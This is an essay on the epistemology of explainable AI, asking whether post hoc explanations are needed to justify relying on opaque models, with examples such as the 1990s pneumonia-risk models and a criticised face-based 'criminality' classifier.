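# Are post hoc explanations needed to justify relying on a machine's output?

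## The question and the terms it needs

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, and it is produced after the model has been trained. Engineers build tools to produce these explanations because many accurate models use computations that nobody can follow, and people in medicine, finance and criminal justice now act on the results. Whether a person needs an explanation of this kind before relying on an output is a question for both explainable AI, the field that develops the tools, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

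### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case from the mid-1990s that both sides of the debate appeal to. A multi-institution project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, and random guessing gets 0.5. The team nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

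The reason came from another model, a rule-based learner. It was less accurate than the networks, but it produced rules that a person could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

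Nobody saw the rule inside a neural network, but the team inferred that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not find out what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, leading a network to score pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could fix it there by changing a single weight.

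Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the first team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. This was close to the performance of the old networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients.

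The rule-based learner exposed the asthma pattern, and Caruana and colleagues recommend a model that people can read and edit, without a post hoc explanation. Retellings often confuse these points. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) attribute the asthma prediction to a neural network that doctors then ignored, and they read Caruana as concluding that a post hoc explanation was necessary.

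An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The researchers tested their models on patients they had held back from training, but those patients had gone through the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma rule raises a model's score on such a test.

### Trained models and opacity

A trained model is a formula containing numbers that a training procedure has set from examples. In the pneumonia data, each example is a patient, with 46 features (age, asthma, blood tests and so on) and a recorded outcome. The procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. Programmers choose the kind of formula and the procedure, but nobody writes the resulting rules.

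How readable the result is depends on the formula. The 2015 model, called a GA2M, has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ a baseline, each $f_j$ a curve for one feature and each $f_{ij}$ a surface for a pair of features. For pneumonia there were 56 such terms, each of which fits on a small graph. The left-hand side is the risk of death in log odds, so a patient's score is a sum. Starting from a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of one in ten, a term that adds a full point brings the risk to about 23%. To remove the asthma rule, an expert sets one graph to zero. A neural network offers no such handle, because it passes the features through successive layers of intermediate values, and the influence of asthma spreads over many numbers and depends on the other features.

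This condition is usually called opacity, and the usual definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. A process is essentially opaque to a person if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of those elements. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and have too many steps.

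This definition makes opacity a relation between a process and a person. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes a bank that knows why its system refused a loan but does not tell the applicant from a bank whose own analysts cannot find out. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds a time limit, so that opacity depends on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make it.

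Opacity does not by itself make a result unjustified. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display is accurate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) recounts his own answer for computational science, which was to drop the demand for transparency and look for justification in how often a process gets things right.

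People who do want to see into the computation can use an interpretable model, one simple enough to follow directly, like the GA2M. Or they can keep the opaque model and add post hoc explanations of its outputs, such as a list of the features that counted most. Theunissen and Browning point out that a second machine-learning system often produces these explanations, so the user now depends on two. This raises the question of faithfulness, or whether the explanation correctly reports what the model computed. The question does not arise with an interpretable model, since the formula that people read is the one that produces the output. Even then, people may need knowledge from outside the model. The asthma graph shows that asthma lowers the score, but it took people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics to explain why and to see that the score was dangerous.

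### Justified belief and its defeat

A belief is epistemically justified if there are good grounds for thinking it true. A justified belief can still be false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must have access to the grounds. Internalists hold that a justified person can find what supports the belief, at least on reflection, while externalists deny this.

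Process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979) introduced the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* He observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which yield unjustified beliefs, usually lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to truth. The more reliable the process, the better justified the belief, so someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat 30 yards away is better justified than someone who glimpses it from afar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs must be well above one half but need not reach 100%, and the exact threshold is vague. The believer need not be able to defend the belief. Goldman argues that someone who once had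 compelling evidence but has forgotten it can still be justified, even if they can't say why they hold the belief.

Internalists usually press Laurence BonJour's 1980 objection. He imagines Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman simply finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is not justified, however reliable the process that produced it. Someone who accepts an excellent model's output while knowing nothing about the model looks a good deal like Norman, whereas someone who has read its test results has the kind of evidence Norman lacks.

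Goldman's theory counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so it must be adjusted to cover machines. Durán's computational reliabilism does this by applying the theory to the outputs of algorithms. It still faces a difficulty Goldman himself raised, that any process can be described more broadly or more narrowly and its reliability varies with the description. A pneumonia model might be reliable for patients in general but unreliable for asthmatic patients whom the hospital then sends home.

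Durán describes transparency as placing justification inside the algorithm and reliabilism as placing it outside. This distinction is easily confused with the one between internalism and externalism, which concerns what the believer can access. Test results lie outside the algorithm, yet a doctor can read and cite them. An internalist can therefore ask for accessible grounds without asking for an explanation of the output.

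Whatever the grounds, new information can remove or weaken them. Philosophers call such information a defeater, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives examples of two kinds. In one, Mary thinks she sees a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. She now has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her belief is false. In the other, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has an undercutting defeater, because the widgets may still be red but their look is no longer a reason to think so.

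Goldman allows for defeat, in which a belief loses its justification even though a reliable process produced it. In his example, Jones's parents convincingly but falsely tell him that his memories from the age of seven are fabricated. If Jones goes on believing those memories, he is not justified, even though they are accurate. Goldman says this is because Jones had another reliable process available, taking the testimony into account, which would have led him to drop the belief. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, argues by counterexample that this explanation fails as a general account. If Beddor is right, reliabilists still need to explain defeat in their own terms.

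In the pneumonia case, the asthma rule undercuts a low score for an asthmatic patient because the score reflects care that the patient has not yet received. The 1990s team thought the rule also weakened their grounds for relying on any of the networks' outputs, including those for patients without asthma, since there might be other rules like it. The pattern would have been in the data even if nobody had run the rule-based learner. Many philosophers would say that an unnoticed fact like this can keep a true belief from being knowledge while leaving it justified.

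### Reliance and trust

Much of the writing on this subject is about "trust" in AI. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, analyse trust as reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility on the part of the one trusted. This is why a patient whose physician neglects her may feel betrayed and demand an apology, while a driver whose car will not start is only disappointed. Some philosophers argue that machines can be trusted in this full sense, and others that only the people behind them can. We can ask whether explanations are needed without settling that dispute, because relying on a model means believing or acting on the basis of its output, and we can ask what justifies this without assuming that the model has goodwill.

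### Four questions about one output

Suppose a pneumonia model gives an asthmatic patient a low risk score. Someone might ask why the model gave that score. With the GA2M, the complete answer is that these terms, with these values, added up to this sum. A second question is whether the patient really is at low risk. The list of terms does not settle this, and the answer depends on what happens next. The output may well be true if she goes to intensive care and false if she goes home. A third question is whether the model is usually right across many patients, which the AUC of 0.857 partly measures.

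Finally, someone might ask whether using the model is fair to those affected. If the hospital sends the patient home to save money, she bears the risk of the error. In other settings, people object to the criteria used to make the decision. Müller observes that someone who is refused a credit card and asks "why?" wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just its causes, and may suspect discrimination. That suspicion could be warranted even if the lender's model predicts defaults well.

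People debating explanation tend to switch between these questions, often using the single word "why" for all of them. The disagreement over justified reliance is about which answers a person needs before acting on an output as true. One position is that relying on an opaque model is justified only if its output can be explained. A second is that tested reliability is enough. A third is that a person must also know how the model came to be trained as it was and which cases it suits.

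## The case that explanations are needed

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the Explanation View as the claim that a doctor is justified in using an opaque model's output only if someone offers her a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. The view makes explanation a necessary condition, so one clear case of justified reliance without an explanation would refute it as a general rule. Its defenders could still hold it for a narrower class of decisions, as Holm does.

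### The access argument

The simplest argument for the view is that a person who cannot say how an output arose has no grounds for believing it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A person is justified in believing an output only if they have grounds for it.
2. The grounds for an algorithm's output are the steps by which the algorithm reached it.
3. When a model is opaque, only an explanation gives a person access to those steps.
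4. So a person is justified in believing an opaque model's output only if they have an explanation.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) rejects this argument but defines the standard behind it. By this standard, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to it, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that this really was the path.

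In one of Durán's examples, a system called BenevolentAI searched biomedical data and research papers and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A graph of the relationships it had used showed that baricitinib acts on one protein involved in the virus's entry into cells and on others involved in inflammatory signalling, while some rival drugs act only on the first. The example makes the standard look attractive because the graph gave researchers who read it grounds for believing the output. But those grounds were facts about proteins, which a pharmacologist could look up, and they would have been just as good if the system had reached baricitinib in some other way.

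Most post hoc explanations offer less. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model around a single prediction and lists the features that counted for and against it. If a model predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against. This list describes what influenced the model, but it takes medical knowledge to judge whether those are good reasons to think the patient has flu. The second premise conflates an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, with a justification, which gives reasons why the judgement is a good one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) draw the same distinction in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

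Durán gives an example in which fully explaining a network's output would not justify believing it. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it reached an AUC of 0.954. To check that it had not merely memorised chance patterns, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang could point to everything inside the network that accounts for its performance and still have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of the curve of their mouth. Durán allows, in a note, that an explanation might show that the network used nothing of scientific relevance, which would give people a reason to doubt the output.

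The second premise also leaves out test results, which a doctor can cite without knowing any of the steps. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that even internalists can accept such grounds.

Clause (b) of Durán's definition raises a further problem for post hoc explanations. The doctor needs reasons to believe that the explanation shows how the model actually reached its output, and she cannot compare it with the computation because she cannot follow the computation. Hatherley and colleagues note that these explanations only approximate the model, so it may be unclear why anyone should accept them. The most natural evidence would be tests showing that the explanation tool is usually right. But someone who accepts that evidence has already accepted tested reliability as a ground for belief, and would need a further reason to reject it for the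 model itself.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A better argument starts from the ways in which good test results can mislead. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a neural network that classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer by using non-medical information that has found its way into the image. Researchers call this a shortcut. The argument is:

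1. A model can do well on tests by using a feature in a way that will mislead people in practice.
2. If it has done so in the case at hand, its test results are no reason to believe this output.
3. Only an explanation shows whether it has done so in the case at hand.
4. So a person with test results and no explanation is not justified in believing the output.

The pneumonia project is the best-known support for the first premise. Caruana and colleagues thought the asthma rule was a smaller problem than the chance that the neural networks had learned similar rules that nobody could look for. In their view, that chance ruled out the networks, so they wanted a model whose every term an expert could inspect before a hospital used it.

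The second premise also seems right. A flaw like the asthma rule undermines any score it affects, and the model's good record with other patients doesn't change that.

The third premise is false as it stands, because people also find such flaws without explanations. A second model trained on the same records revealed the asthma rule. Koskinen (2023) describes another case in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch of jumbled colours. If a photograph includes the printed patch, image classifiers label the photograph a toaster, whatever else it shows. Brown's team exposed this weakness by attacking the classifiers, and Koskinen notes that it is still not entirely clear why the attack works.

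Explanations have one advantage over tests. A tester has to suspect a problem with asthmatics before checking how a network treats them. If an explanation listed asthma among the reasons for a low score, a doctor who had suspected nothing would see it.

This only works if the doctor can recognise the shortcut. Ratti notes that the features a network uses often match no human concept. Holm discusses a related problem with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area mattered but not which of its features did, and doctors tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they themselves find significant there. If a shortcut lay next to a tumour, doctors would find the map reassuring. Holm thinks that adding a written description of the features would reduce this problem.

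The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, which establish only that a hidden flaw is possible. A mere possibility does not usually make a belief unjustified. A factory visitor can justifiably believe that the widgets are red without first checking for red lamps. That changes if the visitor has already found a red lamp in the next room, which was roughly the pneumonia team's situation. So the argument is strong where people have specific reasons to suspect shortcuts. They then need some way to look for them, and an explanation is one way.

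### Who can answer for an opaque model

Koskinen's own argument is about responsibility. It draws on a view, common among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together, that she calls the necessary trust view. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, and often a member lacks the expertise even to try. So scientists have to trust each other to be honest and careful, in the sense of trust in which a colleague can betray them. Koskinen's argument can be put like this:

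1. Scientists who depend on work they cannot check must be able to trust someone who can answer for it.
2. For an instrument, this is someone who understands how it works and can take responsibility for it.
3. Nobody understands an essentially opaque model in this way.
4. So scientists who depend on such a model have nobody they can trust to answer for it.

The second premise caused no trouble with older instruments. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it. But even the developers of an opaque image classifier cannot follow its computation. Koskinen is especially concerned about value judgments, such as which kind of error is worse, because a classifier may embody judgments that no person made or can defend.

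She concludes only that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how this kind of science fits with the need for trust. She does not object to using opaque models to suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify by other means. She does not think that post hoc explanations solve the problem, because nobody can guarantee that they describe how the model reached its conclusion. If her argument succeeds, it counts against relying on opaque models even when they come with explanations.

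One objection is that human minds are opaque too. An experienced radiologist may be unable to say fully how she recognises a tumour, and people often invent reasons for their judgements afterwards. Koskinen replies that, in science, the justification of a claim does not depend on the mental process that led to it. A researcher who reaches an idea by a hunch still has to give a public justification that others can examine. A claim that comes out of an opaque model may have no such independent justification, only a more or less accurate analysis of the process that produced it.

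Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the second premise. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding its inner workings, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters argues that the first meaning is too demanding. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old does what he does, yet they are responsible for the damage he causes. And if responsibility required fully understanding inner workings, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own conclusions. On the second meaning, developers can take responsibility for opaque models. Peters adds that Koskinen's stricter standard would let companies disclaim responsibility for a product by pointing out that it is opaque.

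The example of the child is weaker than the example of the scientist. Parents may have to pay for a broken window, but that does not mean they can vouch for what their son says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a response later that year, which Peters (2024) quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. Developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for releasing tools that they cannot vouch for, but they lack the informed *epistemic* responsibility that science requires. For that, someone must be able to describe the basis of the classifications on request and explain the criteria behind individual ones. She says that post hoc analyses of a model do not give scientists what they need to evaluate a conclusion, as a human colleague can.

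Second, Peters asks what colleagues need. Suppose a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify the diagnosis, she points to the plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her earlier classifications have been highly accurate. Most people would accept that as a good justification, though it does not fully describe what went on in her head. Peters argues that an opaque model with an explanation tool could in principle supply the same three things. Developers can also check whether the features the tool highlights matter, for example by masking them and seeing whether the model's performance drops, or by comparing the results of several tools. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof, but says that agreement between several can give strong support.

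The radiologist's training and record have direct counterparts in a model, but neither is an explanation of an output. When she points to the plaques, she shows her colleagues evidence about the patient, and they can look at the scan and judge for themselves. It hardly matters whether the plaques prompted her diagnosis. A heat map over the same region shows what influenced the model. It helps her colleagues in the same way only if they look there and see plaques, and then they are relying on their own reading of the scan. Koskinen's demand for public justification is therefore a demand for evidence that bears on the claim, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model might not contain any.

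Another difference is that people can be held to the reasons they give. If the radiologist cites plaques today and ignores them in the next patient, a colleague can challenge her, and she may change how she reads scans. Peters accepts that current explanation tools do not regulate a model's later behaviour in this way, but answers that developers can regulate it by monitoring the model and constraining or retraining it. That is a reasonable answer for faults that show up over many cases, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to question one output now.

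By the end of the exchange, Koskinen and Peters are closer than they first appeared. Koskinen had read Peters as saying that it is enough for a researcher to have verified a model's reliability. Peters denies this and lists further conditions, including that scientific experts take part in the design and that the model's post hoc explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful. So Peters also thinks that scientists need explanations, though not complete or perfectly faithful ones. The argument from human opacity does show that full transparency cannot be the standard, because no scientist meets it.

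Holm bases an argument for explanations on doctors' responsibilities. In shared decision-making, a doctor and a patient deliberate together from the same information. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor may have good reason to think the recommendation is correct, since others have validated the system. But the doctor cannot tell the patient why the system ranks this operation above the alternatives, so Holm concludes that decisions of this kind require an explanation. For other medical decisions, Holm allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

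On this argument, the doctor can be justified in believing the output, but she lacks information to deliberate with. A list of influential features may not provide it. The patient presumably wants to know how likely she is to survive with each treatment and how each would affect her life. The doctor might learn that from clinical trials without knowing how the model computed its output.

### Control for some purposes and not others

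Koskinen and Holm both assume that opacity deprives the people in charge of something they need. Ratti argues that whether it does depends on what those people are trying to do. Scientists have what Ratti calls epistemic control over a tool to the extent that it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires that what the tool does conform to the field's standards and that scientists be able to establish that it does. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist be able to follow, in the field's terms, how the tool arrives at its results. A standard laboratory method for copying DNA meets both conditions, since biologists can check each step against accepted benchmarks and say how the result came about.

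Ratti applies this to cancer genomics. One aim of the field is to explain a cancer's mechanism, including which genes and proteins are involved and how they interact. A large machine-learning model is no use for this if biologists cannot match its parts, and the relations between them, to parts of a mechanism. They then cannot tell whether it meets their standards for an explanation, so tracking fails. Another aim is to sort tumours into molecular types. Biologists can check whether the model's classes pick out stable conditions by comparing them with clinical and laboratory measures. They can do this without knowing how the model represents anything, so Ratti finds that opacity does not undermine control for this purpose.

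This weakens the third premise of Koskinen's argument. A biologist who has checked a tumour classification against independent measures can answer for it, at least in part. Ratti adds that people choose the training data and the measure of success. They decide, for instance, whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, and they can defend that decision openly. This addresses part of Koskinen's worry about values, but not her worry about choices that arise inside the model during training.

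The argument is only as strong as the independent measures it relies on. Ratti's own example of a shortcut is also a classifier, and it fails the tracking condition despite its high accuracy. If the comparison measures came from the same flawed records as the training data, they would not reveal the fault, just as testing on the held-back patients did not reveal it in the pneumonia project. Ratti also worries that, in the long run, biologists who adopt these models may drift towards classification and prediction because the models are good at them, and give less attention to the mechanisms they originally wanted to explain.

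### Interpretable models instead of explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares the worry about opaque models but thinks that post hoc explanation is the wrong remedy. The argument of Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), comes to this:

1. A post hoc explanation misrepresents, at least in part, how an opaque model reached its output.
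2. An interpretable model avoids this problem, because people can follow the computation itself.
3. An interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.
4. So in high-stakes decisions people should not use an opaque model unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match it.

Holm answers the first premise by comparing explanations to the ideal gas law, which is false of every real gas but still helps people understand how gases behave. An explanation that simplifies a model might likewise help people understand how the model behaves. But physicists have tested the gas law thoroughly, and Holm accepts that explanation methods still need to become comparably well established.

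The third premise is the most disputed. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Rudin calls it a myth that one must be traded for the other. She finds that simple models often do about as well as neural networks when the data are structured and have meaningful features, as medical records often do. In the pneumonia study, too, the readable model came close to the old networks. Interpretability may even raise accuracy, because people who can read a model can spot problems in the data and fix them before the next round of training. Peters cites two later studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which simpler models matched or beat complex ones.

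The evidence is thinner for images and text. Hatherley and colleagues report that in 2019 Rudin and Joanna Radin pointed to several image-recognition systems that researchers had made more interpretable without much loss of accuracy, and suggested that an interpretable model might always be possible. That is still a conjecture. Nobody has built an interpretable substitute for a large language model, so anyone following Rudin's rule has no alternative to use for the tasks people now give to such models.

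Others question how interpretable the supposedly simple models are. Ferrario and Loi observe that a decision tree with a thousand nodes, or a linear regression on hundreds of variables and their interactions, is arguably no more interpretable than other models. Räz (2023) examines generalised additive models, the family to which the pneumonia model belongs, and considers them interpretable only to a certain degree. An expert can inspect the pneumonia model's 56 graphs one by one. If it had several thousand, each graph would be just as readable, but nobody could survey the whole model, and it would become opaque in Humphreys's sense.

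Interpretable models might be the better choice even if they are less accurate, though the bioethicist Alex John London has argued against this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London says that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that offset the loss of accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its outputs, and that experts tend to reject an algorithm's advice, especially when they have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand and use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore.

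Some invented figures show how this could happen. If a model is right in a share $a$ of cases, doctors follow it in a share $h$, and otherwise they use their own judgement, which is right in a share $d$, then the share of correct decisions is

$$ha + (1-h)d$$

provided that doctors are no more likely to follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong, and judge equally well in the cases where they do not follow it. Let doctors on their own be right 75% of the time. An opaque model that is right 90% of the time, and that they follow in 60% of cases, leads to correct decisions in 84%. An interpretable model that is right only 87% of the time, but that they follow in 90% of cases, leads to about 86%. If training persuaded the doctors to follow the opaque model in 80% of cases, it would come out ahead again, at 87%.

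Hatherley and colleagues claim only that an interpretable model may do better in some cases, which London's condition about offsetting benefits allows. Their argument also bears more on which model a hospital should buy than on what a doctor is justified in believing. If doctors ignore an accurate model because they dislike its opacity, patients lose the benefit, but the doctors might still have been justified in relying on it. Hatherley and colleagues seem to accept this, since they argue that designers have reason to build interpretable models even if the doctors' preference for them is a prejudice.

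In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity matters in medicine because it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work for new patients, and harder for doctors and models to make good decisions together. Grote compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretable design as responses to these problems and finds interpretable design the most promising.

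## The case that tested reliability is enough

In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, argued that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. London thinks doctors are right to use such treatments if trials and experience show that they help. He thinks doctors should judge an opaque model the same way, by carefully testing whether its answers are right and whether patients do better when doctors use it.

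Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early when these people got more cancer and died more often than the control group. London concludes that a plausible account of why something should work is often weaker evidence than a good test of whether it does.

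Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a drug is the wrong comparison for a diagnostic model. The doctor who prescribes a drug makes the decision herself and can give reasons, for instance that it has worked for patients with similar symptoms. Since a diagnostic model takes over part of her decision, Buijsman compares it with an MRI scanner, whose workings people can explain in detail. But the doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is the kind London has in mind, and a doctor who relies on a tested model can likewise say that it has been right about similar patients. A more important difference is that a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while researchers usually test a model by comparing its outputs with recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia project, those records were a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital acted on the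 model.

London's own reading of the pneumonia case relies on this difference. Asthmatic patients did die less often under the care that hospitals actually provided, so he calls the prediction actuarially correct. Someone who wanted to know which patients were likely to die under standard care could have relied on it, and might have used it to find groups who needed more care than they were getting. But deciding whom to send home requires knowing what would happen if the hospital changed the care, and nobody had tested the models on that. The problem is not limited to asthma, since every patient's outcome reflects treatments missing from the records. London concludes that people should validate a model for a specific decision and use it only for that decision, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions. He does not think they need to interpret the model, and he warns that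 those who do may mistake its associations for causes.

This explains the error well, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have caught it in time. London recommends prospective trials, in which hospitals use a model on new patients and record how they fare. In such a trial, some asthmatic patients might have died at home before anyone noticed the fault. The rule-based learner revealed the fault without exposing patients to that risk. So it can be worth looking inside a model before a trial, even if the trial is what finally justifies relying on it.

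### Computational reliabilism

Durán has developed a general theory, computational reliabilism, of why tests and similar evidence can be enough. He and Nico Formanek introduced it in 2018 to explain why scientists can believe the results of computer simulations they cannot follow step by step. In 2021 he and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI, and his 2025 chapter extends it to algorithms across the sciences.

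In the chapter, Durán says that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. People must specify, code and maintain such an algorithm using reliability indicators, which are methods, metrics and practices that count as evidence of reliability.

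Durán uses "most of the time" to refer to the outputs an algorithm would produce, rather than those it has produced so far. He calls this a propensity. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". A new model can therefore be reliable before anyone has used it, and a lucky streak does not make a bad model reliable.

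This makes a track record evidence of reliability, and the evidence can be strong or weak. Suppose a model makes no errors on $n$ test cases, drawn at random from the population in which people will use it. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which falls below 5% once $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. A clean record on 1,000 cases is thus good evidence that the model errs less than 0.3% of the time in that population. It is much weaker evidence about any other.

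Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One concerns technical performance. For example, researchers can validate a model that forecasts the course of a disease by comparing its forecasts with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Another concerns scientific practice, including how far developers have built accepted knowledge into the algorithm. BenevolentAI, the system that picked out baricitinib for COVID-19, drew on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán thinks this makes its output better justified than the same output from a program that merely found patterns in data.

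The remaining type is social and covers the debates, tests and replications through which other scientists accept or reject a result. After researchers announced the baricitinib finding, a group led by Ennio Favalli warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The researchers who had used BenevolentAI largely agreed, and researchers continued work on the drug with a clearer idea of which patients it might harm.

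Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary for justification but not sufficient, even when the algorithm also has a sound scientific basis. He acknowledges that he does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. The theory therefore gives less help in the cases where people most need it, such as when a model does well in tests but has little connection to accepted science.

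Durán and Jongsma also argued that explanation tools only move the opacity from the model to the tool. The tool that draws a doctor's heat map may be as opaque as the model. She would then need to make the tool transparent too, and the same problem would arise again. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly argues that explanations will not solve the problem unless people trust both the system and the explanations.

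Buijsman replies that many explanation tools are not opaque, because they do not use machine learning. People may still doubt whether the explanations are accurate, but some kinds are easy to check. If a tool reports that a certain change to the input would alter the output, anyone can make the change and run the model again. So the regress does not arise for modest claims about how a model responds to an input. But Buijsman concedes that tools that support only modest claims do not make the model transparent.

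### A face classifier with a high score

Wu and Zhang's face classifier is a difficult case for the view that tested reliability is enough, because it did well in tests, with an AUC of 0.954. About 1,120 of the photos showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. Despite the test results, Durán treats the classifier as unreliable and denies that its outputs could justify calling someone a criminal, however accurately it classifies photos.

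The last part of that verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition. If the network would usually be right when it called someone a criminal, it would be reliable, and people would be justified in believing it. Durán must either deny that it would usually be right or require something besides reliability.

There are good reasons to deny it. Durán takes the score to mean that the network classifies about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures only how well the network ranks photos from one group above photos from the other. How often its labels are right also depends on where users set the cut-off and what share of the people they test are criminals. Suppose that, at some cut-off, the network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. In Wu and Zhang's collection, where about 40% of the photos came from the criminal group, roughly 85% of the people flagged would belong to that group.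 In a population where 1% of people are criminals, the figure would be about 8%, even though the network would distinguish the two groups equally well.

The network may also have learned something about the photos instead of the people. Wu and Zhang tried to control for lighting, angle and clothing, but Durán doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied collection. Their test with random labels does not show which the network learned, because randomising removes every systematic difference between the two groups, including any difference in how the pictures were taken or selected.

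People can use what they know about crime to judge whether a test result will carry over to new cases. Durán complains that Wu and Zhang's categories have no connection to criminal psychology, social research on crime or theories of criminality. If nothing known about crime suggests that the curve of a mouth reveals it, a high score more probably reflects a quirk of the collection. Reliability is still what justifies belief in the output, and this background knowledge is a reason to doubt that the network is reliable.

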